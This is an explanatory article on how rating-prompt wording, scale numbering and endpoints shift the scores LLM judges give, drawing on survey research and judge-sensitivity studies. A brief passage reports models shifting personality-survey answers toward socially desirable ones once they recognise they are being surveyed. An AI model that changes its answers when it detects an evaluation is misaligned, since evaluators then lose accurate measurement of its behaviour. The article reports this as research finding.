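# How Prompt Wording and Scale Endpoints Shift the Ratings Language Models Give

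## How a language model produces a rating, and how a shift in ratings is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. Given a text, an instruction and a numeric scale, the model returns a number. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, to distinguish it from the model or person that wrote the text. The number should depend on the text, but it also depends on the rating prompt, which is everything else the judge receives: the instruction, the scale, and any written criteria or examples.

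One prompt for rating a summary begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)". Another gives the same scale, with the same meanings for 1 and 5, and then reads "what score does this text deserve?" Most people would take these for the same question. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent 250 summaries to 25 judges, each summary under two of five such wordings. One judge, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the same score under both wordings for 67% of the summaries and different scores for the rest.

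Ratings of this kind now replace human ratings in many settings. Social scientists use them to place texts on scales of political leaning, sentiment and toxicity, the three tasks on which *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested five models. AI developers use them to check the behaviour of new models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 sessions per model in which an investigator model probes the new model in simulated scenarios. A separate judge model then scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as hallucination and self-serving bias. Because the judge scores every transcript on every dimension, relevant or not, Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. Such a comparison needs a fixed rating prompt. If the prompt changes between releases, a change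 in the judge's scoring can look like a change in the model's behaviour. Even with a fixed prompt, a judge that avoids the top of the scale will understate the gap between a bad model and a very bad one.

### From prompt to digit

A language model reads and writes tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. The item and the rating prompt reach the judge as one long string of tokens. From that string the judge computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and turns the logits into probabilities for what comes next:

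p(t) = exp(z(t) / T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u) / T)

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. When the prompt ends with a request for one digit, most of the probability usually falls on the digits of the scale. Suppose that, when rating a summary at T = 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "4" and 0.40 to "3". If the temperature is set to zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the score should be 4 every time. At T = 1, it samples tokens according to their probabilities, so the score is 4 in about 60% of runs and 3 in the rest.

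The recorded score is only the most probable digit. A model that gives "4" a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.60 are both recorded as 4, unless the researcher also reads the probabilities, for instance to compute a probability-weighted average of the digits.

The wording of a prompt can change the rating because the judge computes its logits from the tokens of both the instruction and the item. If a reworded prompt lowers the probability of "4" for a summary from 0.60 to 0.40 and leaves 0.60 on "3", the score at temperature zero drops by a whole point. A summary that started with 0.95 on "4" would keep its score after losing the same 0.20. Score changes from rewording therefore occur mostly on borderline items, and the size of a score change is a poor guide to the size of the change in probability.

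Depending on how the model's vocabulary splits numbers, "85" on a 0–100 scale may be one token or two. If it is two, the model generates the tens digit before the units digit. A score such as 3.5 usually takes several tokens.

The judge computes each token from everything before it, including what it has already written. With the plain prompt that Jo and colleagues used, the judge returned only a final score. With their longer prompt for political leaning, it first scored five dimensions, including economic policy and government authority, and then gave an overall score. The input for that overall score therefore included the five earlier scores as well as the text being rated and the instructions.

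Written reasoning works the same way. A judge that first writes a paragraph about a summary's gaps in logic may by then have nearly all its probability on "3". The chance has not gone away. It has moved into the reasoning, since another run might produce a kinder paragraph and a 4. Formally, the probability of a score s is a sum over all the reasoning texts r that the judge might write:

P(s) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(s given r)

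A researcher who reads only the digit probabilities at the end of one run gets P(s given r) for a single r. This distribution can be far more concentrated than P(s).

### Terms for scales and for scoring habits

A 1-to-5 scale is ordinal, which means its scores have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. The distance from 1 ("incoherent") to 2 may be larger or smaller than the distance from 4 to 5 ("very coherent"). Jo and colleagues note that researchers often treat the steps as equal. Averaging scores also treats them as equal, as do most of the measures below.

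The endpoints are the lowest and highest scores on the scale. An anchor is the description or example attached to one score. The coherence prompts above have anchors at the endpoints only, while the 5-point political scale in the study by Jo and colleagues has one for every score, from "far left" to "far right". A rubric is a fuller set of written criteria for assigning scores.

Three scoring habits are easy to confuse, because each can lower the number of 5s.

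Severity is a judge's tendency to score the same items lower than other raters do, and leniency is the opposite. A severe judge gives 4s, 3s and 2s to items that other raters give 5s, 4s and 3s. Statistical rater models can estimate a judge's severity separately from the quality of the items.

Central tendency is a compression of scores toward the middle. The judge turns 5s into 4s and 1s into 2s, and leaves middle scores mostly unchanged. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found this pattern, which they also call endpoint compression, when they had models score clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment.

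A judge has endpoint bias if it gives either endpoint of the scale more often or less often than the items warrant. Central tendency also involves the middle scores, and a judge that has it shows endpoint bias at both ends, because it gives both endpoints too rarely. Endpoint bias can also occur without central tendency, as when a judge gives too many 5s.

### The measures

Here xᵢ is the reference score of item i, usually a human rating, yᵢ is the judge's score, and n is the number of items. A bar marks a mean. In a comparison of two prompts without reference scores, x can stand for the scores under one prompt and y for the scores under the other. The measures then show how much the two sets of scores differ, but not which prompt gives better scores.

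- Mean shift: ȳ − x̄.
- Standard deviation, the spread of one set of scores: √( Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / n ).
- Endpoint share: the fraction of items that receive the lowest or the highest score.
- Exact agreement: the fraction of items with yᵢ = xᵢ. Within-one agreement also counts items on which the two scores differ by one.
- Rank correlation (Spearman's): replace the scores in each set by their ranks, with tied items sharing the average rank, then compute Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ) on the ranks.
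- Weighted kappa: 1 − Σ w(a,b)O(a,b) / Σ w(a,b)E(a,b). O(a,b) is the fraction of items with reference score a and judge score b, and E(a,b) is the fraction that chance alone would produce, given how often each score occurs in each set. With the common quadratic weights, w(a,b) = (a − b)², so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss.
- Intraclass correlation, in the single-rater form for absolute agreement: (I − E) / (I + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(R − E)), with k raters. I, R and E are the mean squares for items, raters and leftover error from an analysis of variance, a standard way of splitting the variation in a table of scores.
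- Calibration slope, from a regression of judge score on reference score: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². A slope of 1 means that the judge's average score rises by one point for each point in the reference.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, chose the intraclass correlation over the ordinary correlation coefficient for comparing human and model ratings. The ordinary coefficient reflects relative order but not calibration, so a judge that scored every item one point below the human rating would still have a correlation of 1. The intraclass correlation would fall because the rater term R grows when the raters' means differ.

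Scores from different scales must be converted to a common range before they can be compared. Jo and colleagues use z = (r − a) / (b − a), where r is the raw score and a and b are the endpoints, so a 3 on a 1–5 scale and a 5 on a 0–10 scale both become 0.5. They then measure how far each score moves and, separately, whether the text changes category. In their example, which has three equal categories of toxicity, a move from 0.30 to 0.36 takes a text from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", while a larger move from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves it in the top category.

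Safety evaluations use similar cut-offs. In Bloom, Anthropic's tool for building automated tests for a described behaviour, the main figure is the share of test conversations that the judge scores at 7 out of 10 or higher for the presence of that behaviour. A prompt that turned many 7s into 6s would lower this figure sharply, but one that only turned every 10 into a 9 would not change it.

### Ten items, worked through

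Suppose ten items have reference scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5. A compressed judge gives 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, raising both 1s to 2, lowering both 5s to 4, and leaving the rest unchanged. A severe judge gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, lowering every score by one point except the 1s, which are already at the bottom of the scale.

| Measure | Reference | Compressed judge | Severe judge |
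| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| Endpoint share | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Share of 1s, share of 5s | 20%, 20% | 0%, 0% | 40%, 0% |
| Exact agreement | – | 60% | 20% |
| Within-one agreement | – | 100% | 100% |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | – | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation | – | 0.87 | 0.82 |
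| Calibration slope | – | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For the compressed judge, the products of the deviations from the mean add up to 12 and the squared deviations of the reference scores add up to 20, so the slope is 12/20 = 0.6. For its weighted kappa, four of the ten items are off by one, so the average squared difference is 0.4. The average squared difference expected by chance is the sum of the two variances plus the squared difference in means, or 2.0 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.8. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/2.8, or about 0.86.

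Mean shift, rank correlation and within-one agreement can all miss endpoint bias. In the example, the compressed judge never uses an endpoint, yet its mean shift is zero, its rank correlation is 0.95 and its within-one agreement is 100%. Weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation do fall, but to values many researchers would accept, and both are higher for the compressed judge than for the severe one. Exact agreement falls further but doesn't show where the errors are. The standard deviation, the slope and the endpoint share show the bias most directly. The endpoint share should be reported separately for each end, because the severe judge has the same 40% total as the reference scores even though all its endpoint scores are at the bottom.

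Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 score 597 clock drawings from 0 to 5. Its scores were within one point of the reference score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the 91% for an image model trained for the task. But GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings whose reference score was 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 whose reference score was 5.

A low slope alone is weak evidence of central tendency. The slope equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so it drops when a judge compresses its scores and also when a judge is bad at telling items apart. A judge that picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would have a slope near zero and still use the endpoints 40% of the time. Noise also flattens the slope a little, even without a preference for the middle, because a judge can only err upward on a 1 and downward on a 5. Errors in the reference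 scores flatten it too. The slope may also barely change when there is a real problem at the ends of the scale. In the clock study, GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the trained image model's, a small but statistically detectable gap. A low slope is good evidence of central tendency when the standard deviation is also low and endpoint scores are missing.

### The repeat baseline

Repeat agreement is how often the judge gives the same score when given the identical prompt again. Anyone attributing a difference in scores to wording needs to know this first, because prompt sensitivity is only the change beyond what repetition alone produces.

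If the judge gives an item score k with probability pₖ, two runs of the same prompt agree with probability Σpₖ². For the summary with probabilities of 0.60 for "4" and 0.40 for "3", that is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The reworded prompt reversed the two probabilities, so its repeat agreement is also 0.52. One run under each wording agrees with probability Σpₖqₖ, where q stands for the probabilities under the new wording, which gives 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A researcher who looked only at that last figure might attribute the entire 52% disagreement rate to wording, even though two runs of the same prompt would disagree 48% of the time. The difference of 0.04 matches the general expression that Bellibatlu and colleagues give, ½Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

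At temperature zero, the same change in probabilities would take agreement on this item from 100% to 0%. A noisy judge can therefore look less sensitive to wording than a steady one, even when a rewording changes their underlying probabilities by the same amount.

In the JudgeSense results, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same rating across wordings on 67% of the summaries and DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer Chinese model, on 62%, so they look about equally unstable. But Llama's repeat agreement, its agreement when the same prompt was run again, was 100%, so wording accounts for the full 33-point drop. DeepSeek's repeat agreement was only 67%, so the drop attributable to wording is five points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. That smaller drop doesn't show that DeepSeek is the more stable judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose main measure is this difference between the two agreement rates,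 treat a small difference as uninformative when repeat agreement is low, and they draw no conclusion from any result with repeat agreement below 90%.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will repeat its rating. Nearly all the judges in that study ran at zero, yet repeat agreement ranged from 63% to 100% across judges and tasks. The provider's servers can also introduce variation. Some models do not let users set the temperature. Jo and colleagues report that Google ignores custom temperatures for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and that OpenAI tells users to leave the setting out when reasoning is on.

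How much the baseline matters depends on the measure. Random variation largely cancels in a mean over hundreds of items, so it mostly widens the margin of error for a mean shift. It does not cancel in an agreement rate or in an average of absolute differences, which stays above zero even when two runs differ only by chance. Jo and colleagues use such an average to measure the effect of a new scale, without correcting for variation between repeated runs. They ran three of their five models at temperature 1, so some of the shift they report must be sampling noise. Anthropic's error bars for Bloom show the standard deviation over three repetitions, which covers run-to-run variation but not how the scores would change with a different rating prompt.

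A baseline measured in one setup also does not carry over to another. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 twice on the same coherence prompts through a direct connection, and it repeated its score 99.8% of the time. When they sent the prompts in batches of fifty through an agent harness, software that lets a model work through tasks with tools, that rate fell to 68%.

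## Questionnaire studies of people and of models

Survey researchers studied the wording of rating questions for decades before anyone put such questions to a language model. Their main tool is the split-ballot experiment, in which a randomly chosen half of the respondents get one version of a question and the other half get another. A difference in the answers beyond chance must therefore come from the version.

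### How numbers change the meaning of a label

In July 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life so far. Each person saw a card with a ladder of eleven numbers, running from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The numbers ran from 0 to 10 on some cards and from −5 to +5 on others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report in *Rating Scales* that 34% of the people shown the 0 to 10 ladder chose a number from 0 to 5. Only 13% of those shown the −5 to +5 ladder chose a number in the equivalent range, −5 to 0. With both ladders recoded to 0–10, the mean was 6.4 for the first group and 7.3 for the second.

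The share choosing the top rung barely changed, from 3% on the first ladder (10) to 4% on the second (+5). Most of the movement was inside the scale, where the share choosing the middle rung fell from 20% to 9% and the share choosing the rung two below the top rose from 20% to 35%. A change in numbering can therefore shift a mean by almost a full point while barely affecting how often the highest score is chosen.

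Schwarz and colleagues considered two explanations. People may dislike giving themselves a negative number, or the numbers may change what the label means, so that "not at all successful" means an absence of success next to a 0 and outright failure next to a −5. In a second experiment, 101 students anonymously rated either their own success and childhood happiness or their parents'. The signed scale raised the mean success rating from 5.96 to 7.38 for the students themselves and from 7.04 to 8.13 for their parents. The increase should be larger for self-ratings if embarrassment caused it. The analysis showed no such difference, but only about a dozen students answered each of the eight versions of the questionnaire.

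In the third experiment, 22 students read another person's answers instead of rating themselves, and guessed facts about that person. When the person had rated satisfaction with their own health at −4 on the signed scale, readers guessed 2.2 visits to the doctor in the past month. When the rating was 1 on the 0–10 scale, which is the same rung, they guessed 1.0. The sample is tiny, but this is the most direct evidence that the numbers alter how people read the scale. The effect also occurs without the ladder picture. Schwarz (1994), in *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, found that people rated all the politicians in a survey higher on a −5 to +5 scale than on a 0 to 10 scale, both by telephone and by mail.

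Later experiments mostly found smaller effects in the same direction. In *The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales*, Sangster, Willits and colleagues ran 24 experiments comparing scales numbered −3 to +3 with scales numbered 1 to 7, without pictures. In seven of them, students or faculty rated how desirable their university was as a place to get an education. The share of answers above the midpoint was five to nine percentage points higher on the −3 to +3 scale in all seven, and the difference in distributions was statistically significant in five. The gap in the German survey was 22 points.

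In their survey of Montana farmers and ranchers, the questions about cattle did not concern crop farmers, who chose the midpoint more often when its number was 0 than when it was 4. They apparently took 0 to mean "no effect" but did not read 4 that way. So besides pushing answers upward, signed numbers give the midpoint a clearer meaning, which attracts people who have nothing to report.

Verbal labels can override the effect of a scale's numbers. In *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) compared web survey scales numbered −3 to +3 with scales numbered 1 to 7, and also varied whether the two ends had shades of one colour or of two. The numbers had a consistently larger effect than the colours, and the colours mattered only when the labels gave little help. The researchers proposed that people rely on words first, then on numbers,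 then on visual cues. Toepoel and Dillman (2008) tested this hierarchy on a Dutch panel in *Words, Numbers and Visual Heuristics in Web Surveys*. In one experiment, 1,340 people gave satisfaction ratings on a five-point scale with various numbers and colours, and with labels either on every point or only at the ends. According to the journal version of the paper, changing the numbers and colours affected answers only when the middle points had no labels.

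Sangster and colleagues also found no significant effect in the four experiments where every point had a label. But those experiments used different questions from the rest, so the Dutch study, which varied the labels on the same questions, is better evidence. If judges responded as people do, renumbering would matter most for prompts that describe only the two endpoints, such as the coherence prompts in JudgeSense. The human data cannot settle this, so it is a prediction to test in the experiments that give signed scales to judges.

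### Central tendency without a dislike of extremes

A Likert scale is a row of ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People tend to avoid the ends of the scale, a pattern called central tendency. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Likert Scales and Central Tendency*, Igor Douven (2018) attributes this to people being uncertain and having to summarise their uncertainty in one answer, rather than to timidity about giving an extreme answer they know is right.

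The argument runs as follows.

1. A respondent is rarely sure which score fits. What they have is closer to a set of probabilities over the scores.
2. The questionnaire accepts one score, so the respondent must turn the probabilities into a single estimate.
3. A sensible estimate keeps the expected error small. If the cost of an error grows with its square, the best estimate is the mean of the distribution. If the cost grows in proportion to the distance, it is the median.
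4. At an endpoint, uncertainty can spread in only one direction. Someone who thinks the answer is probably 5 can have doubts about 4 and 3, but not about 6.
5. The mean, and often the median, therefore lies inside the scale even when the endpoint is the most likely score.

Suppose a respondent assigns a probability of 0.45 to a score of 5, 0.35 to 4 and 0.20 to 3. The mean is 4.25 and the median is 4. The expected squared error is 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 4 = 1.15 for an answer of 5 and 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.65 for an answer of 4. This respondent should therefore answer 4, even with no dislike of 5s. Someone equally unsure about an item in the middle of the scale can have doubts on both sides, which cancel out.

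Douven reports two studies in support of the account. *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings* (2026) draws on the account to interpret a mid-scale rating as a sign of moderate evidence, though others might read it as indecision.

A related explanation comes from research on perception, where people's estimates of a size or a quantity drift toward the average of the things they have been shown. If the evidence about one item is noisy, it makes sense to combine it with what is known about items in general:

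estimate = w × evidence + (1 − w) × average item, where w = V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the items and N is the variance of the noise. More noise makes w smaller and the pull toward the average stronger. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021) used a model of this kind to predict that people with less confidence in a judgment would show a stronger pull, and their data matched the prediction.

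The two explanations make different predictions when nearly all the items in a set deserve a 5. The perceptual account predicts that scores will drift toward the top of the scale, because that is where the average item is, whereas Douven's account predicts that they will still drift inward from the endpoint. Both imply that people who are sure of their answers will use the endpoints freely. In *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* (2026), viewers rated animated materials on qualities such as "fluid" and "wobbly", and their ratings clustered at the two extremes. The researchers attribute this to strong categorical impressions. This fits both accounts, but the researchers inferred the strong impressions from the ratings themselves, so the study illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

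### What models did with questionnaires in 2023 and 2024

Once chatbots became widely available, researchers began giving them questionnaires written for people, some to describe a model's "personality" and others to replace human survey respondents. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models in them are several generations old. They also differ from judging because the model answers questions about itself or its opinions, so no item has a correct score. But the researchers ran the tests that later work on judges would need, and they found three ways in which the answers depended on something other than the content of the question.

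The simplest effect was agreement with statements regardless of their content. Personality questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", to check for this. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They reversed the scores on statements worded in the opposite direction by subtracting each from 6, then subtracted the average of these reversed scores from the average for the other statements. A consistent respondent should get about 0, while one who answers 5 to everything gets 4.

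The human average was close to 0. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both scored 1.5, far outside what chance would produce from the human distribution. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. In a second experiment, the models answered a 60-item questionnaire in the role of many different characters. Human answers to that questionnaire fall into five groups, one per trait, but none of the models reproduced this structure. An average score on such a scale can therefore mislead, because a model that agrees with everything gets a middling score on extraversion, as does a moderately extraverted person.

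The number of questions in the prompt mattered too. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, split a 100-item personality questionnaire into batches, started a new session for every batch and varied the batch size. As it grew, answers drifted toward the end of the scale that people consider desirable. For GPT-4, the average scores on the 1–5 scale were:

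| Trait | 1 question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism (low is desirable) | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

All the other models drifted in the same direction, and larger and newer models generally drifted more. The average change from one question per prompt to ten was 0.12 points for Llama 2 and 0.67 for Llama 3.

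One possible cause of the drift is that when a model answers several questions at once, its earlier answers influence its later ones. Another is that the model recognizes it is taking a personality survey, and Salecha and colleagues have evidence for this. When they told GPT-4 that it was taking one, its answers to a single question shifted about as much as they otherwise did with five questions at once, although there were no earlier answers to influence it. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could also identify the source of five random questions as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The drift persisted under paraphrasing, reordering and temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Reversing every statement cut it by about half, so a tendency to agree may explain part of it but not all.

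The number of questions asked together is part of the rating prompt. A judge that scores a transcript on several dozen dimensions at once might give different scores if it received them one at a time. The personality studies do not show that it would, because they had models describe themselves, and it is less obvious what "desirable" means when a model describes someone else's text.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison with people in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*. They took questions from the Pew Research Center's US opinion panel and altered them in five ways known to change human answers, such as reversing the order of the options, removing the middle option, or replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden". As a control, they also introduced typos and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found not to affect people. This gave 2,578 pairs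 of questions. Nine models answered every question 50 times at temperature 1, which averaged out much of the run-to-run variation.

None of the nine models matched the human pattern on all five alterations, and some moved significantly in the opposite direction. All nine changed their answers in response to typos or scrambled letters. The researchers compared the models with published human trends rather than new human answers, so the study can show a mismatch in direction but not in size.

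### Free-text answers and newer models

Newer models still appear to be sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, using questions from the World Values Survey. Larger models were generally more stable, but paraphrasing changed the answers of all nine. All nine also favoured whichever option came last, whereas people answering written surveys tend to favour the first.

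Other researchers have changed how the model gives its answer. Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had models play consumers and say whether they would buy a product. When asked directly for a number, the models produced unrealistic distributions of scores. So the researchers asked for free-text answers instead and used a second model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared this embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each score. The closer the answer was to a statement, the more probability they gave that score.

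On 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reached 90% of the reliability that people achieve when surveyed twice, and its score distributions resembled the human ones. This suggests that part of the problem with direct ratings arises when the model turns an opinion into a digit. The result is weaker evidence about the opinions themselves, because the method spreads probability over several scores by design, which may produce some of the realistic spread. Rewording the reference statements, which act as anchors, can also shift the scores.

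### Similar patterns, different causes

When a model avoids 1s and 5s, the evidence so far gives good reasons to doubt that it does so for the same reason as a cautious person.

Douven's respondent assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 to scores of 5, 4 and 3, and answers 4, which has the smallest expected error. A judge with the same probabilities on its digits, run at temperature zero, gives a 5 because that is the most probable digit. So uncertainty alone does not make such a judge avoid endpoints. It could if training had taught the model to put most of its probability on the safest score, but that is an additional assumption. If the researcher instead takes the probability-weighted average of the digits, the result is 4.25, so the averaging moves the rating away from the endpoint.

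Tjuatja and colleagues tested more directly whether wording affects models for the same reason it affects people. People with firm opinions are less affected by question wording. If the same were true of models, they should change their answers more on questions where their original answers were more spread out. In seven of the nine models there was no such relationship, and in the other two it was weak.

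Questionnaire studies offer little support for the popular explanation that models learn to avoid scale endpoints from human preferences. The hypothesis is reasonable, because developers usually train chatbots by having people compare pairs of answers and then making the preferred kind more likely. If those people distrust extreme verdicts, a model might learn that a 4 is safer than a 5. But when Tjuatja and colleagues compared Llama 2 models before and after such training, the trained versions were generally less affected by the wording changes that affect people, so the training had not passed on human survey habits in general. The trained versions were more affected by typos and scrambled letters, with effects 81% larger on average.

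One result in that study, by contrast, is consistent with an aversion to extremes. When the researchers removed the middle option from a five-point scale, four of the five preference-trained models moved toward the mild options more strongly than the Llama 2 models without preference training did. But a model would also move this way if it had often chosen the middle option and then took the nearest one left. Even random answers would shift somewhat, from 40% mild to 50%, because two of the original five options are mild and both remain among the last four.

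A proper test would compare versions of one model saved before and after preference training, keeping any other training steps separate. Both versions would rate the same items under the same prompt, including many that clearly deserve a 1 or a 5. If models inherit endpoint avoidance through preference training, the trained version should give both 1s and 5s less often, even on these obvious cases, where uncertainty cannot be the reason. Fewer 1s but more 5s would instead suggest that the model had become more lenient.

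Even that result would show only that the training caused the model to avoid extreme scores, not that the model learned to do so from people. To test whether it did, researchers would need to show that the people who supplied the preferences disliked extreme scores, and then retrain the model on preferences from people who did not. If the retrained model avoided extreme scores less, the best explanation would be that the original model had learned the avoidance from people. Without such an experiment, a finding like the absence of 0s and 5s in GPT-5's ratings of clock drawings could reflect inherited caution, poor perception of the drawings or an unclear rubric.

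## Experiments that reword the instruction

Some rewordings of a rating prompt are meant to keep its meaning, such as replacing "factually correct" with "accurate". The scores should then stay the same, and any change larger than the normal variation between repeated runs is a flaw in the judge. Other rewordings are meant to change the scores, such as adding "be strict" or "use the full range", and a judge whose scores stayed the same would be faulty. If an experiment mixes the two kinds, researchers can't tell whether its judges are unstable or following instructions.

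### The same request in two wordings

JudgeSense is a test of rewordings that are meant to keep the meaning. Besides rating the coherence of summaries, the 25 judges of Bellibatlu and colleagues decided whether statements were true, chose the more relevant of two passages for a search query, and chose the better of two chatbot answers. The four tasks have 880 items in total, all from existing collections with human labels. Each task had five instructions, and each item came with two of them. One factuality pair reads:

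- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

Every judge received each item four times, twice under each wording. Against a repeat agreement of 99.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same coherence score across wordings for only 79.2% of the summaries, a loss of 0.206. The average losses over all judges were:

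| Task | Items | Possible answers | Judges counted | Average loss | Loss reliably above 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 250 | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 130 | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance | 250 | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | Not established |

The averages leave out any judge whose repeat agreement on a task was below 0.90. This rule removed 11 of 98 results, six of them for coherence. Because repeat agreement is part of the calculation, keeping only the high values tends to raise the loss. Without the rule, the coherence loss falls to 0.158 and the relevance loss rises to 0.039, but the conclusions stay the same.

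The last column depends on how independent the judges are. Eight companies trained the 25 models, seven of which are Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from one company share training data and methods, so a weakness in one is likely to appear in the others. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore treated only the companies as independent, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger.

All four losses remain statistically different from zero, but this result is easy to get, since any difference between a judge's probabilities under the two wordings makes the expected loss positive. A more useful test is whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful in practice, although they chose this threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Coherence and factuality pass this test. Preference narrowly fails after a correction for running four tests,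 and relevance fails by a wide margin.

The finding that ratings are the least stable task is well supported. Of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, 14 lost the most agreement on coherence. From an earlier version with three Anthropic judges, the researchers had also concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They withdrew that conclusion after testing 25 judges, whose coherence loss ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Model size doesn't explain this range. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable.

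JudgeSense includes no OpenAI model, and nobody independent checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement. An automated audit confirmed that the two instructions in each pair allow the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question, but it could not confirm that "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same thing to a judge. This is a small concern for coherence, because all five instructions use "coherence" or "coherent" and describe scores of 1 and 5 in the same way.

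### Five answers against two

Ratings may be less stable simply because there are more possible answers. Suppose that a judge's opinion of each summary is a point on a line from 0.5 to 5.5, and that its score is the nearest whole number. If the opinions are spread evenly and a rewording lowers them all by 0.1, then 8% of the summaries change score, because the line has four boundaries between scores. With only two possible scores, and so one boundary, 2% would change.

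Bellibatlu and colleagues checked this by repeating the calculation with every 4 or 5 counted as "high" and every 1, 2 or 3 as "low". The coherence loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so about three-fifths of it came from the width of the scale. The remaining loss was still about 1.3 times the factuality loss. The split is approximate, because a different cut-off would have removed a different share. It matters only for explaining the instability, since anyone who uses the 1-to-5 ratings will still see the full loss of 0.181.

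The remaining gap may be related to the task's difficulty. Only six of the 25 judges matched the rounded human coherence score on more than 40% of the summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it on 35%. Many of the summaries were probably borderline cases for judges this uncertain about the right score.

Conversely, a task with two answers can hide instability. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models an original evaluation prompt and four paraphrases of it, on 12 datasets. Identical judgements were more common on yes/no tasks than on tasks with 1–5 or 1–10 scales (0.32 against 0.14). After correction for chance, however, agreement was lower on the yes/no tasks (0.21 against 0.28). The tasks also differed in subject, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of answers. Still, it is a reason not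 to treat the small JudgeSense losses on relevance and preference as proof of stability.

Agreement rates also don't show whether scores rose or fell. If 18 of 100 summaries change by one point, the mean can stay the same or move by up to 0.18, depending on whether the changes cancel out. In JudgeSense, the weighted kappa between the two wordings has a median of 0.82, which suggests that most changes were only one point. We would need the mean shift for each pair of wordings to tell whether any of the five coherence instructions makes judges more severe.

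### Which rewordings change the answer

Replacing single words seems to matter less than restructuring the sentence. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a model to take an investor's viewpoint and say which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They used five wordings and sampled 20 answers for each at temperature 1. Restructuring the clauses changed the result by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points from the original. Using synonyms changed it by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

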